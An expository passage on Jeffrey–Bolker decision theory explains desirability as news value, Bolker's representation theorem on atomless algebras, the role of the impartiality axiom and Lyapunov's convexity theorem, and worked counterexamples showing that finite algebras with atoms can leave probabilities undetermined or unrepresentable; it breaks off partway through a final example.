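# Atomless propositional algebras and preference without maximally specific worlds

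## What does it mean to rank propositions, and what is an atomless algebra?

Jeffrey–Bolker decision theory is a theory of rational preference in which an agent ranks propositions. A proposition is something that can be true or false and that an agent can believe or want to some degree, such as "it rains tomorrow" or "I take the early train". The agent ranks her possible actions, the events that might happen to her and the possible outcomes on a single scale. The theory's central mathematical result, a theorem by Ethan Bolker, gives conditions under which such a ranking comes from a probability (a measure of how strongly the agent believes things) and a utility (a measure of how much she values them). The theorem makes the unusual assumption that every proposition, however detailed, divides into more specific ones, so no proposition in the ranking describes a complete world.

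The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1926–2002) devised the theory. According to James Joyce's biographical entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*, he studied with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, designed computers at MIT, and finished *The Logic of Decision* (1965) during a year at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where the logician Kurt Gödel had invited him. In *Richard Jeffrey, Curriculum Vitae*, Jeffrey credits the book to his own long labor and to "Bolker's and Gödel's merciful midwifery". Bolker was then a young mathematician writing a Harvard dissertation. He recalls in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* that he came to the problem while hoping to prove theorems about the spaces used in quantum mechanics. He published the mathematics as *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (1966) and applied it to Jeffrey's theory in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of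 Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967). Bolker had his theorem before Jeffrey's book came out, and Jeffrey (1978) wrote in *Axiomatizing the logic of decision* that the theorem "made it possible".

### One scale for acts, events and outcomes

Most decision theories sort the world into kinds before any ranking begins. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory became the standard one, separated acts, states of the world and consequences. An agent has beliefs about states, attaches value to consequences, and chooses among acts. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, explains that Jeffrey gave up this sorting because the same fact can be a different kind of thing for different people. Flooding in low-lying areas is a state for someone buying a house there and a consequence for someone deciding environmental policy. Jeffrey treats acts, states and consequences all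 as propositions. An act is a proposition that the agent can make true at will, so "I take the bus" belongs to the same collection as "the traffic is heavy" and "I arrive late".

An agent can prefer one proposition to another even when nobody can choose either of them. On the usual reading, given by Joyce (2000) in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, she prefers X to Y when, all things considered, she would rather learn that X is true than learn that Y is true. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, accordingly describes desirability, the value an agent gives to a proposition, as "news value". Rain tomorrow can be welcome or unwelcome news whether or not anyone controls the weather, and the most welcome news may be quite unlikely. A proposition that is bound to be true, such as "it rains or it doesn't", is no news, so it ranks level with the agent's present expectations,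 and good news ranks above it.

### The desirability formula

How welcome a piece of news is depends on what it would probably bring with it. Suppose A can be true in several ways, A₁, A₂ and so on up to Aₙ, where no two of them can be true together and one of them must be true if A is. Then

des(A) = P(A₁ | A) × des(A₁) + P(A₂ | A) × des(A₂) + … + P(Aₙ | A) × des(Aₙ)

where P(A₁ | A) is the probability of A₁ given that A is true. In words, the desirability of a proposition is the average of the desirabilities of the ways it could be true, and each way counts in proportion to its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the freedom this leaves. One can divide "it is raining" coarsely, by whether we go to the beach, or very finely, by the number of millimeters that fall in an hour.

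Each desirability on the right-hand side is itself an average. Savage gave "a refreshing swim with friends" as an example of a consequence, meaning an outcome whose value does not depend on any further uncertainty. The economist and philosopher John Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, replies that a swimmer might get cramp and drown, so the value of the swim depends on how likely these things are.

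Suppose "I swim" divides into swimming without cramp, with probability 0.98 and value 10, and swimming with cramp, with probability 0.02 and value −15. The value of swimming is then 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−15) = 9.5. The −15 is no more basic than the 9.5, because it is also an average. Given a cramp, surviving has probability 0.99 and value −5, and drowning has probability 0.01 and value −1005, which gives 0.99 × (−5) + 0.01 × (−1005) = −15. The −5 is an average too if four in five of the cramps that swimmers survive are brief, with value −2, and the rest are long, with value −17, since 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × (−17) = −5. Drowning can also be divided further, for example by what happens to the swimmer's children.

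However she divides it, the value of the swim stays put:

| How "I swim" divides | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| No cramp; cramp | 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−15) | 9.5 |
| No cramp; cramp and survival; cramp and drowning | 0.98 × 10 + 0.0198 × (−5) + 0.0002 × (−1005) | 9.5 |
| Survival; drowning | 0.9998 × 9.703 + 0.0002 × (−1005) | 9.5 |

The last row groups the outcomes differently from the first. It combines the swims without cramp and the cramps that the swimmer survives, and 9.703 is the rounded average for this group, assuming that swimmers drown only from cramp. The totals agree because the chance of drowning given a swim is the chance of cramp given a swim times the chance of drowning given cramp, or 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002. Replacing the value of cramp with its own average therefore only multiplies out a bracket and leaves the total unchanged.

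Joyce calls this property partition invariance (a partition is a division into incompatible cases that cover everything) and holds that any reasonable account of choice must have it. People face decisions they can describe only roughly. If a rough description and a fine one led to different answers, an agent could trust her answer only after spelling out everything she cared about.

Bolker arrives at the same formula from a quotient. If the value of a proposition is its desirability multiplied by its probability, then des(A) = value(A) / prob(A). When incompatible propositions are combined, their probabilities and values add, while their desirabilities average. Value, probability and desirability are related in the same way as mass, volume and density. If a block of wood is set on a block of lead, their masses and volumes add, but the density of the two together is between that of wood and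 that of lead. If the swim has probability 0.5, its value is 4.75, of which 4.9 comes from swims without cramp and −0.15 from swims with cramp.

Ranking propositions by their value as news has a controversial consequence. In a case that Broome takes from David Lewis, you and your twin each decide separately whether to act nice or nasty. If both are nice, each gets 5; if both are nasty, each gets 1; if one is nasty and the other nice, the nasty one gets 7 and the nice one gets 0. The two of you think alike, so suppose there is a 0.9 chance that your twin does whatever you do. By the formula, "I act nice" is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and "I act nasty" is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. Yet whatever your twin does, you get more by being nasty, and your being nice does not cause her to be nice. Critics conclude that the formula confuses evidence with cause. Broome grants that this may well count against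 Jeffrey's theory as a guide to choice, but argues that it does not count against the theory as an account of value. He says it really would be better for you if you acted nice, and you would be right to be pleased to learn that you were going to. That distinction is sensible, and what follows about dividing propositions concerns the account of value.

### Algebras with atoms and without

We could keep dividing the proposition about a swim as long as there were more questions to ask about the swim. The agent's collection of propositions determines whether this can go on forever.

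Jeffrey and Bolker take the collection to be a Boolean algebra, which means that applying "and", "or" or "not" to its members always gives another member. Three yes/no questions are enough to build one: will it rain tomorrow, will the train run late, and will the library be open? There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to answer all three, and each, such as "rain, late train, library open", is a proposition in the algebra. Every other proposition is a disjunction (an "or" statement) of some of these eight. "It rains" is the disjunction of the four that include rain. A disjunction can include or leave out each of the eight, so the algebra has 2⁸ = 256 propositions. One of the 256 leaves out all eight and so cannot be true. Jeffrey excludes it from the ranking because there are no ways it could be true to average over.

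The eight full answers are the atoms of this algebra. An atom is a possible proposition that does not divide into two smaller possible ones, where a smaller proposition implies the original but is not implied by it. No possible proposition in the algebra is more specific than "rain, late train, library open", but this is far from a complete world because it leaves open nearly everything that will happen tomorrow. Adding a fourth question splits each atom in two, giving 16 atoms and 65,536 propositions. A proposition is an atom only relative to an algebra, and an atom amounts to a complete world only if the algebra includes every distinction there is. An algebra built from finitely many questions always has atoms.

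An atomless algebra has no atoms, so every possible proposition in it divides into two smaller possible ones, which divide again, and so on without end. One example starts with a point somewhere on a line segment of length 1 and the propositions of the form "the point lies in S", where S is any part of the segment that has a definite length, even a part made of many scattered pieces. These propositions form an algebra that does have atoms, because "the point lies exactly at 0.3" does not divide. The atoms disappear if we count two parts of the segment as the same whenever they differ only by a set of length zero. A single point then counts as the same as the empty set, which is the impossible proposition. Any part S that does not count as empty has positive length and can be cut in half. As a cut moves along the segment from left to right, the amount of S to its left grows from zero to the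 whole of S without jumping, so at some position it is exactly half.

Ignoring sets of length zero removes atoms, and it also has a use within the theory. If length stands for probability, a set of length zero is a proposition the agent is certain is false, so adding it to a disjunction never changes the average. Broome reports Bolker's view that an agent can leave such propositions out of the algebra. Broome thinks this may be all right for one person's preferences, but when several people share an algebra, it requires the substantive assumption that they all give probability zero to the same propositions.

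As with the swim, the desirability of a proposition about the segment is an average of utilities. Suppose the utility at each point is its distance from the left end, so that it runs from 0 to 1. The proposition "the point lies in the left half" then has desirability 1/4, the average over that half. The right half has desirability 3/4, and the whole segment has 1/2, the average of the two. The individual points have utilities, but no possible proposition in the algebra picks out a single point, and changing the utility at one point leaves every desirability the same.

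Bolker also assumes that the algebra is complete, meaning that it contains every infinite disjunction and conjunction ("and" statement) of its members. An algebra can be atomless without being complete. One example contains only the propositions about an endless series of coin tosses that some fixed number of tosses is sure to settle. It has no atoms, because each proposition divides according to how a further toss lands. It is not complete, because it leaves out "the first head comes on an even-numbered toss". That proposition is the disjunction of "tails, heads", "tails, tails, tails, heads" and infinitely many others, and no fixed number of tosses is sure to settle it. The line-segment algebra is both atomless and complete.

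Atomless algebras are compatible with the existence of possible worlds. Philosophers commonly identify a proposition with the set of worlds in which it is true, and Broome introduces Jeffrey's theory this way. But the algebra need not contain every set of worlds, and Broome notes that an atomless one cannot contain a set with just one world in it. So propositions can be sets of worlds without the agent having an attitude to any individual world.

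Further distinctions are easy to think of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests dividing any proposition by how some coin would land if someone tossed it. Jeffrey (2004), in *Subjective Probability*, notes that one can refine "head" into a head that faces north and a head that does not, and that "there is no point at which the process of refinement has to stop". Bolker assumes something stronger, that the agent's ranking already covers all the refinements. The desirability formula doesn't need them. Given any probabilities above zero and any values for the eight atoms of the rain, train and library algebra, the formula fixes the desirability of the other 247 possible propositions. So the formula doesn't explain why Bolker's theorem needs an algebra with no atoms.

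## What does Bolker's theorem say, and where does it use endless division?

The desirability formula turns probabilities and values into a ranking. Bolker's theorem goes in the opposite direction. It starts from an agent's ranking of propositions and shows that if the ranking obeys certain axioms, some assignment of probabilities and desirabilities would produce exactly that ranking. Mathematicians call this kind of result a representation theorem. Deriving numbers from a ranking takes a great many comparisons, which are available because propositions can be divided endlessly into more specific ones.

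### The theorem and its axioms

Write A ≽ B if the agent ranks A at least as high as B, A ≻ B if she ranks A higher, A ~ B if she ranks them level, and A ∨ B for "A or B". Broome gives the theorem in the following form. Take a complete atomless Boolean algebra, remove the impossible proposition, and let an agent rank everything that is left. If her ranking obeys the axioms in the table, there are a probability P and a signed measure v such that

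A ≽ B exactly when v(A) / P(A) ≥ v(B) / P(B)

A signed measure adds up over incompatible propositions as a probability does, but it can be negative. The desirability of A is v(A) / P(A), so v is the quantity called value in the last section, desirability times probability. The desirability formula follows because v and P both add up over incompatible propositions.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
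|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent can compare any two propositions. | A ≽ B or B ≽ A |
| Transitivity | Her comparisons never go round in a circle. | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C |
| Continuity | If A₁, A₂, … widen step by step until together they make up A, or narrow down to A, their ranks approach that of A. | If B ≻ A ≻ C, then B ≻ Aₙ ≻ C for every n from some point on |
| Averaging | For incompatible A and B, "A or B" ranks between them, or level with both if they are level. | If A ≻ B, then A ≻ A ∨ B ≻ B; if A ~ B, then A ~ A ∨ B ~ B |
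| Impartiality | For incompatible A and B that rank level, a test of whether they are equally probable gives the same answer whichever third proposition the test uses. | If A ∨ C ~ B ∨ C for one C that is incompatible with both and not level with them, then A ∨ D ~ B ∨ D for every D incompatible with both |

Completeness of the ranking differs from completeness of the algebra, which means that the algebra contains the disjunction and conjunction of any set of its propositions, even an infinite one. Continuity depends on the completeness of the algebra, because the limit of the sequence A₁, A₂, … must be in the algebra to have a rank. The theorem also assumes that the agent is not indifferent between all propositions. If she were, her ranking would not constrain her probabilities.

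Averaging is the most intuitively appealing axiom. I can swim with or without a cramp, so "I swim" could hardly be better news than the better of those two possibilities or worse news than the worse. Broome concludes that averaging is much weaker than the independence axiom, which other theories of expected utility use in its place. Independence covers mixtures of two prospects in any proportions, including proportions that exist only because someone has set up a lottery, whereas averaging covers only disjunctions, whose disjuncts keep the probabilities they already have.

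### A test for equal probability

Impartiality needs more explanation, and the easiest way in is to see how a ranking can reveal a probability. Suppose A, B and C are incompatible, with these numbers:

| Proposition | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 |

An observer who knows only how the agent ranks propositions can still conclude that B is less probable than A. The observer sees that the agent ranks A and B equally and C above them. By the formula, "A or C" is worth (0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 1) / 0.5 = 0.4, and "B or C" is worth (0.1 × 0 + 0.2 × 1) / 0.3, or about 0.67, so the observer also sees that the agent ranks "B or C" higher. Both combinations are less desirable than C alone. Since A and B are equally desirable, the one that lowers the desirability less must be the less probable.

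A bad third proposition works as well as a good one. Let D have probability 0.1 and desirability −1. "A or D" is worth −0.1 / 0.4 = −0.25, and "B or D" is worth −0.1 / 0.2 = −0.5. The agent now ranks the disjunction with B lower, because B raises the average less above D's −1, and we again conclude that B is less probable. If A and B had been equally probable, the two disjunctions would have tied in both cases. Impartiality is the requirement that a tie with one such third proposition guarantees a tie with all the others. If an agent ranked "A or C" level with "B or C" but "A or D" above "B or D", no single probability could fit her ranking.

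The test works only when A and B are equally desirable. If A were more desirable than B, "A or C" might rank above "B or C" for that reason, and the observer couldn't tell how much of the difference came from probability.

Jeffrey did not claim that impartiality was obvious. "The axiom is there because we need it," he wrote in 1965, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, and he added that the theorem's plausibility justifies the axiom. Broome points out that the explanation of why the test works relies on the desirability formula, which the axioms are supposed to support. He finds the same circularity in Savage's theory. Savage tests whether two events are equally probable by seeing whether the agent cares which of them a prize depends on, and his fourth postulate is that the answer doesn't change with the prize. Broome judges impartiality "neither more nor less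 unsatisfactory" than that postulate.

The Stanford Encyclopedia nevertheless offers an argument that any reasonable person satisfies impartiality. Suppose you are indifferent between A and B, prefer C to both, and are indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C". You must find A and B equally probable, since otherwise you would prefer the disjunction that gave C the better chance. That equality doesn't depend on C, so the tie must hold whatever proposition replaces C. The argument is persuasive for an agent who already has a single degree of belief in A and another in B. But the theorem was meant to establish that she has them, and the ranking described below, which fails impartiality, shows how much the argument assumes.

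### From comparisons to numbers

The test shows only whether one proposition is more probable than another, less probable, or equally probable. To learn that B is a third as probable as A, the observer needs a scale, which he can make by dividing A into equally probable parts.

Suppose A divides into two incompatible parts that rank level with A and tie in the test for equal probability. Each part then has half the probability of A. Divide each part again in the same way, and there are four parts, then eight, and so on. By averaging, any group of these parts also ranks level with A and so with B, which means that the test can compare B with one part, two parts or any other number. Joining each to C and seeing where "B or C" falls gives tighter and tighter limits. With the numbers above, "B or C" is worth about 0.667, and the comparisons go as follows:

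| A divides into | "B or C" ranks below | and above | So P(B) / P(A) is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 parts | 1 part or C (0.727) | 2 parts or C (0.571) | 1/4 and 2/4 |
| 8 parts | 2 parts or C (0.727) | 3 parts or C (0.640) | 2/8 and 3/8 |
| 16 parts | 5 parts or C (0.681) | 6 parts or C (0.640) | 5/16 and 6/16 |
| 32 parts | 10 parts or C (0.681) | 11 parts or C (0.660) | 10/32 and 11/32 |
| 64 parts | 21 parts or C (0.670) | 22 parts or C (0.660) | 21/64 and 22/64 |

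The observer sees only the order, not the desirabilities in brackets, which are for the reader. Each halving cuts the gap between the limits in two, so after ten halvings he knows the ratio to within 1/1024. If the halving never ends, 1/3 is the only number that always stays within the limits. Jeffrey covers this kind of measurement in the chapter "From Preference to Probability" of *The Logic of Decision*, where he assumes a "splitting condition" before determining ratios of probabilities.

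The theorem relies on endless division most plainly in this procedure. If the halving stopped because some part of A could not be divided, the limits would stop narrowing, and a range of ratios would fit the ranking.

Division alone isn't enough, because the two halves must be equally probable and also rank level with the whole. In the line segment example, where utility rises from 0 at the left end to 1 at the right, the left and right halves are equally probable, but neither ranks level with the whole, which has desirability 1/2. A suitable half can be found by sliding a window of length 1/2 from the left end to the right. The desirability of the part inside the window climbs steadily from 1/4 to 3/4, so at some position it must be 1/2. This happens when the window covers the middle of the segment, from 1/4 to 3/4. The rest of the segment consists of the two outer quarters, whose desirabilities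 are 1/8 and 7/8. These average 1/2, so together the outer quarters also rank level with the whole.

The sliding window works for any atomless proposition and any pair of measures, once we line up the proposition's parts in some order. The window always contains half the probability as it moves from one end to the other. If it contains less than half of the value at the start, it contains more than half at the end, because it then covers the part that was outside it at the start. The amount of value changes continuously in between, so at some position the window contains exactly half of both the probability and the value.

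The general result is a theorem that Alexey Lyapunov published in 1940 about any finite number of measures on an algebra with no atoms. Each proposition has a list of the amounts that the measures give it. With P and v, the list is a pair of numbers, which can be drawn as a point on a plane. Lyapunov's theorem is that these lists, treated as points, form a convex set, so the straight line between any two of them lies within the set. *Yet another proof of the Lyapunov convexity theorem* (Artstein, 1990) gives a short proof that the set is convex and also compact, so it includes its own boundary. When the theorem is applied to the parts of A, the empty part is at (0, 0) and A itself is at (P(A), v(A)). By convexity, some part of A lies halfway between them, with half the probability and half the value. The same argument gives a part with a third of both, or any other fraction.

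Atoms break convexity because they leave gaps between the points. Elton and Hill's *A generalization of Lyapounov’s convexity theorem to measures with atoms* (1987) bounds the size of these gaps. For n measures, every point that convexity would require is within αn/2 of a point that some proposition occupies, where α is the mass of the largest atom. If α is zero, there are no gaps and Lyapunov's theorem follows.

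Deriving probabilities from comparisons requires endless division even when the comparisons don't involve preference. Joyce presents a 1964 theorem by Villegas about an agent who says only which of two propositions she is more confident in. Villegas assumes some familiar axioms, a continuity condition, and that whenever the agent has any confidence in X, she has less confidence in some part of X, but still more than in the impossible proposition. Under these assumptions, exactly one probability function fits her comparisons. *Subjective inference* (2025) extends this line of work to signed measures, for judgments that can point in opposite directions, such as a detective's judgment that a shoeprint counts against the butler and in favor of the maid. Bolker's theorem also depends on such judgments.

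### A measure for each level of the ranking

Halving compares propositions that rank level with each other. Bolker's account of the theorem shows how the different levels fit together. Bolker (1998), in *The Logic of Decision*, a talk at a symposium in Jeffrey's honor, built it on one function, which he named after Jeffrey:

J(x, A) = x × P(A) − v(A)

Here x is any level of desirability. Since v(A) is des(A) × P(A), the function equals P(A) × (x − des(A)). It is positive if A is worse than x, negative if A is better, and zero exactly when des(A) = x. With the numbers used above, "A or C" gives J(0.5) = 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.05, and "B or C" gives 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.2 = −0.05, so "A or C" is worth less than 0.5 and "B or C" is worth more.

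J is analogous to buoyancy. In a liquid of density x, a block's buoyancy is x times its volume, minus its mass. The block floats if this is positive and sinks if it is negative. If you glue two blocks together, their buoyancies add. You could find a block's density by trying it in different liquids until it neither floated nor sank. J can be used to test propositions in the same way, with each level x corresponding to a different liquid. Bolker left open what J means for decision theory.

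Two properties of J matter for the theorem. At a fixed level x, J is a signed measure, so its values for incompatible propositions add. For a fixed proposition, J increases with x. These properties guarantee averaging, whether or not J has the formula above. Suppose A and B are incompatible, with A at level 1 and B at level 0. At x = 1, J is zero for A and positive for B, so it is positive for "A or B". At x = 0, J is negative for A and zero for B, so it is negative for "A or B". J therefore reaches zero for "A or B" at a level between 0 and 1.

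Bolker proved the converse, that every ranking obeying averaging comes from some function J with these two properties. This step requires an atomless algebra and a continuous ranking, but not impartiality.

To see why averaging by itself produces a measure, fix a level x and take two propositions A and A′ that rank above it and two, B and B′, that rank below it, all incompatible. Say that one balances another if their disjunction ranks exactly at x. Suppose A balances both B and B′, and A′ balances B. For these balances to be consistent, A′ must also balance B′, and averaging ensures that it does. "A or B′" and "A′ or B" are both at x, so the disjunction of all four is at x. That is also the disjunction of "A or B" with "A′ or B′". Since "A or B" is at x, "A′ or B′" must be too, because otherwise the disjunction of all four would rank above or below x. So every proposition has a consistent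 weight at level x, and dividing propositions into smaller and smaller pieces turns the weights into numbers. Broome cites a further lemma from Bolker's 1966 paper, that the desirabilities have no gaps. If the agent ranks one proposition at 2 and another at 3, then for every level in between there is a proposition that ranks there.

### What impartiality adds

A ranking that comes from some J need not come from a probability. Suppose an agent assigns the values 0, 0, 1 and −1 to four incompatible propositions, A, B, C and D. She values a combination of them by taking an average, with equal weights if the result is above 0 and double weight on B if it is below 0. "A or C" and "B or C" are both worth (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5, so she ranks them equally. But "A or D" is worth (0 − 1) / 2 = −0.5, and "B or D" is worth (2 × 0 − 1) / 3, or about −0.33. If her ranking came from a probability, the first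 comparison would make A and B equally probable, but the second would make B more probable.

This agent violates only impartiality. She has one set of probabilities for good news and another for bad. Her J is x times the equal weights minus v when x is positive, and x times the other weights minus v when x is negative. At each level J is a signed measure, and it rises with x, so averaging holds. Spreading the weight and value of each of the four evenly over endlessly many parts makes the algebra atomless.

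The number of measures needed to build the whole family J(x, ·) by scaling and adding shows how far a ranking is from having a single probability. Two are enough if J(x, A) = x × P(A) − v(A), since every member of the family is then built from P and v. The agent above needs three, namely v and her two sets of weights. By Bolker's theorem, impartiality holds if and only if two are enough, in which case the family lies in a plane. Probability is the rate at which J rises with x. For an impartial agent, the rate for A is P(A) at every x, but for the agent with two sets of weights, the rate for B doubles when x is below zero.

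Lyapunov's theorem explains why impartiality leaves no room for a third measure. Suppose the family needed three. Then there are three levels x < y < z whose measures are independent, so that the amounts at levels x and y do not settle the amount at level z. By Lyapunov's theorem the possible amounts form a convex solid, with nothing missing inside it, and this has two consequences:

- Some A and B both rank at y and have the same amount at level x, but have different amounts at level z.
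- Some C has exactly the amount at level x that cancels A's, and some D has exactly the amount at level z that cancels A's.

"A or C" then ranks at x, and so does "B or C", because A and B have the same amount there. "A or D" ranks at z, but "B or D" does not. This violates impartiality, so an impartial agent's family cannot need three measures.

The argument requires A, B, C and D to be incompatible. If they overlap, Lyapunov's theorem makes it possible to replace them with propositions that don't. Broome cites a lemma from the same 1966 paper that supplies these replacements, each with exactly an eighth of the original's value in every measure. They can be made by cutting every overlap into eight pieces that are equal in all the measures and assigning different pieces to different propositions. An algebra with atoms does not guarantee such equal pieces.

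Bolker compared impartiality to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians eventually learned to do without, and he wondered how much decision theory would survive without impartiality. He also called impartiality a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles". Other theories have the agent rank gambles, such as fine weather if a coin lands heads and rain if it lands tails, although, as Broome objects, no coin toss can determine the weather. Jeffrey thought that avoiding such impossible gambles was his theory's main advantage. Bolker has a point, however, because under impartiality the two equal halves of a proposition act like the two sides of a fair coin in every comparison, and repeated halving gives all the other odds. Jeffrey's theory still keeps part of this advantage, since nobody has to imagine a coin controlling anything. The halves are just more specific ways in which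 the proposition could be true.

The plane usually contains many positive measures that could serve as P. So unless desirabilities are unbounded both above and below, the ranking does not fully determine probability and desirability, and two probability measures that fit it can even differ on which of two propositions is more probable.

### Why nothing in the ranking has probability zero

Averaging also implies that no proposition in the ranking can have probability zero. Suppose the agent prefers A to an incompatible B. Averaging requires A to rank strictly above "A or B", but if B had probability zero, it would carry no weight in the average, and "A or B" would be exactly as desirable as A. Broome points out that a similar argument shows v can never be infinite. If A had infinite value, so would "A or B", and the two would again tie.

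In his 1967 paper, Bolker gave the defense mentioned earlier, that an agent can leave such propositions out. Leaving them out never disturbs the rest of the ranking, but it excludes some reasonable preferences. Suppose a friend promises you a fortune if a fair coin, tossed forever, lands heads every time. The probability of this is zero, yet you could sensibly say it would be wonderful news. In Bolker's theory you have no such preference, because the proposition isn't in the ranking.

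The exclusion also limits how many mutually incompatible propositions can be ranked. At most nine can have a probability above 0.1, at most 99 can have one above 0.01, and so on, so one could write all of them in a single numbered list. A point on a segment has too many possible exact positions for any such list, so an agent who obeys averaging cannot rank them all. If there are as many possible worlds as positions on the segment, she cannot rank all the worlds either, even if her algebra has atoms.

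## What goes wrong if some propositions cannot be divided?

The desirability formula works on algebras with atoms, such as the eight-atom algebra of rain, train and library. Any ranking that comes from the formula is represented by the probability and values that produced it. Jeffrey allowed for atoms in *Axiomatizing the logic of decision*, where a model of his theory is any probability on a suitable collection of sets, together with any utility that has an average.

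The problem arises when we derive probabilities from the preference ranking. If the algebra has atoms, a ranking that satisfies all of Bolker's other axioms may fit several probability functions that differ in ways his theorem would not allow, or it may fit none.

### Sufficient and necessary assumptions

Bolker proved that his axioms together guarantee a representation. Several of them are also necessary, meaning that no representation can exist without them. Suppose a ranking comes from a probability and a desirability, and every proposition in it has positive probability. The ranking is then complete and transitive because the ordering of numbers is. If A and B are incompatible, "A or B" ranks between them because its desirability is an average of theirs. The test for equal probability gives the same result whichever third proposition is used, because P(A) and P(B) do not depend on it.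 Atomlessness is not necessary, as the eight-atom algebra shows.

The decision theorist Peter Fishburn, in *Subjective Expected Utility*, a review of theories up to 1980, gives atomlessness as an example of a purely structural axiom, one that does not mention preference. He finds that virtually every theory he reviews relies on strong structural assumptions that the representation does not require. He explains that theorists want simple, convincing preference axioms, but such axioms yield a representation only if the domain is rich. Theorists also want a theory that applies to real decisions, where the domain is usually sparse, which makes the preference axioms complicated.

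Bolker's assumption is sometimes stronger than measurement requires. The procedure in the last section for finding P(B) / P(A) repeatedly halves A but never divides B, so it would still work if B were an atom, as long as some proposition ranked level with B could be halved forever. Serious problems arise when no suitable proposition can be halved.

### Three atoms and two probabilities

A student has applied to two universities and will get a place at her first choice (a), a place at her second choice (b) or no place (c). These are the only atoms in her algebra, and their values are 1, 0.6 and 0. The table gives the desirability of every possible proposition under two probability assignments.

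| Proposition | P(a) = 0.3, P(b) = 0.4, P(c) = 0.3 | P(a) = 0.4, P(b) = 0.3, P(c) = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 |
| a or b | 0.771 | 0.829 |
| b | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| a or b or c | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| a or c | 0.5 | 0.571 |
| b or c | 0.343 | 0.3 |
| c | 0 | 0 |

The values in both columns decrease from top to bottom, so the two probability assignments produce the same ranking. Even an observer who knows all the student's preferences and the three values cannot tell whether she thinks a or b is more probable. The test for equal probability cannot be applied, because it requires two equally ranked propositions and there are none here.

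Many other probabilities give the same ranking as the two columns. If P(c) stays at 0.3 and the values stay the same, P(a) can be anything from 0.19 to 0.44. At 0.19, b is more than two and a half times as probable as a, and at 0.44, a is about 1.7 times as probable as b.

Some looseness remains in atomless algebras too, so it matters what kind of looseness this is. Fishburn states Bolker's uniqueness theorem as follows. If P and v fit a ranking on an atomless algebra, the only other pairs that fit are those of the form

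P′ = m × v + n × P and v′ = k × v + l × P

where k, l, m and n are numbers such that kn is greater than lm, P′ gives the whole algebra probability 1, and m × des + n is never zero. The new desirabilities are then

des′ = (k × des + l) / (m × des + n)

These transformations also preserve rankings when there are atoms. Applying one with k = 1.23, l = 0, m = 0.5 and n = 0.73 to the first column of the table changes the probabilities of a, b and c to 0.369, 0.412 and 0.219 and leaves the order of the seven propositions unchanged. But it also moves the value of b from 0.6 to about 0.717. Bolker's transformations can change the student's probabilities only by changing her values as well.

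No such transformation leads from one column of the table to the other. The three atoms have the same values in both columns, so the transformation would have to keep 0, 1 and 0.6 fixed. Keeping 0 fixed requires l = 0. Keeping 1 fixed then requires k = m + n, and keeping 0.6 fixed requires k = 0.6m + n. Both can hold only if m = 0, so k = n, and n must be 1 for the probabilities to add up to 1. The transformation therefore changes nothing. In an atomless algebra, fixing three different values determines every probability, but in the student's algebra it leaves a wide range of probabilities possible.

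Dividing c would narrow the range. Suppose c divides into three equally probable and equally bad ways of getting no place. By the first probability, "first choice, or one of two of these ways of getting no place" is worth 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, the same as b. By the second, it is worth 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67, which is better than b. The student's ranking of this proposition against b would eliminate at least one of the two columns.

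When an agent compares probabilities directly, the comparisons can sometimes fix the probabilities exactly, even on a finite algebra. If x, y and z are the only atoms, x and y are equally probable, and z is as probable as "x or y", then their probabilities must be 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. *Unique subjective probability on finite sets* (1989) studies cases like this, in which exactly one probability fits the order. There are few of them on small sets, but their number grows rapidly with the size of the set. Preferences on a finite algebra, however, never determine the probabilities uniquely. Their desirabilities have a highest and a lowest value, so some of Bolker's transformations are always available unless the agent is indifferent between all propositions.

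### Six atoms and no probability

A ranking can also obey the axioms and fit no probability. The example comes from an older question about comparisons of probability. Suppose someone ranks all the subsets of a finite set by how probable she finds them, with every nonempty subset above the empty one. Her ranking also obeys a rule due to Bruno de Finetti, that A is more probable than B exactly when "A or C" is more probable than "B or C", for any C incompatible with both. Snow (2005), in *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement*, recounts that de Finetti conjectured in 1949 that any such ranking fits some probability.

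Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg refuted the conjecture ten years later. Conder and Slinko (2004), in *A Counterexample to Fishburn's Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability*, report that it holds for sets of up to four elements and fails at five. With the elements relabeled, the counterexample contains these four comparisons, where {1, 3} means "1 or 3":

| Less probable | More probable |
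|---|---|
| {4} | {1, 3} |
| {2, 3} | {1, 4} |
| {1, 5} | {3, 4} |
| {1, 3, 4} | {2, 5} |

Each column contains 1, 3 and 4 twice, and 2 and 5 once. If a probability fitted the list, adding up the rows would imply that 2P(1) + P(2) + 2P(3) + 2P(4) + P(5) is less than itself.

To construct a list that contains these comparisons and obeys de Finetti's rule, we can give the five elements the weights 1, 2, 5, 6 and 10, order the 32 subsets by weight, and break each tie in the direction of the table. The two sides of each row weigh the same: 6 = 1 + 5, 2 + 5 = 1 + 6, 1 + 10 = 5 + 6, and 1 + 5 + 6 = 2 + 10. The only other ties come from adding the same elements to both sides of one of these. A slight adjustment to the weights could break any three of the four ties in the required direction, so no three comparisons conflict. A failure of transitivity would need only three, so the order is transitive.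 The contradiction requires all four comparisons. Conder and Slinko use a similar method to build larger examples, and call the resulting orders "almost representable".

To turn the list into preferences, let the elements 1 to 5 be five equally bad ways for a parcel to go astray, and let a sixth atom, g, be that the parcel arrives. The agent ranks the 63 possible propositions as follows:

- She ranks g highest.
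- Next come the propositions "S or g", where S is one or more of the ways to go astray. She ranks "S or g" higher the less probable S is according to the list.
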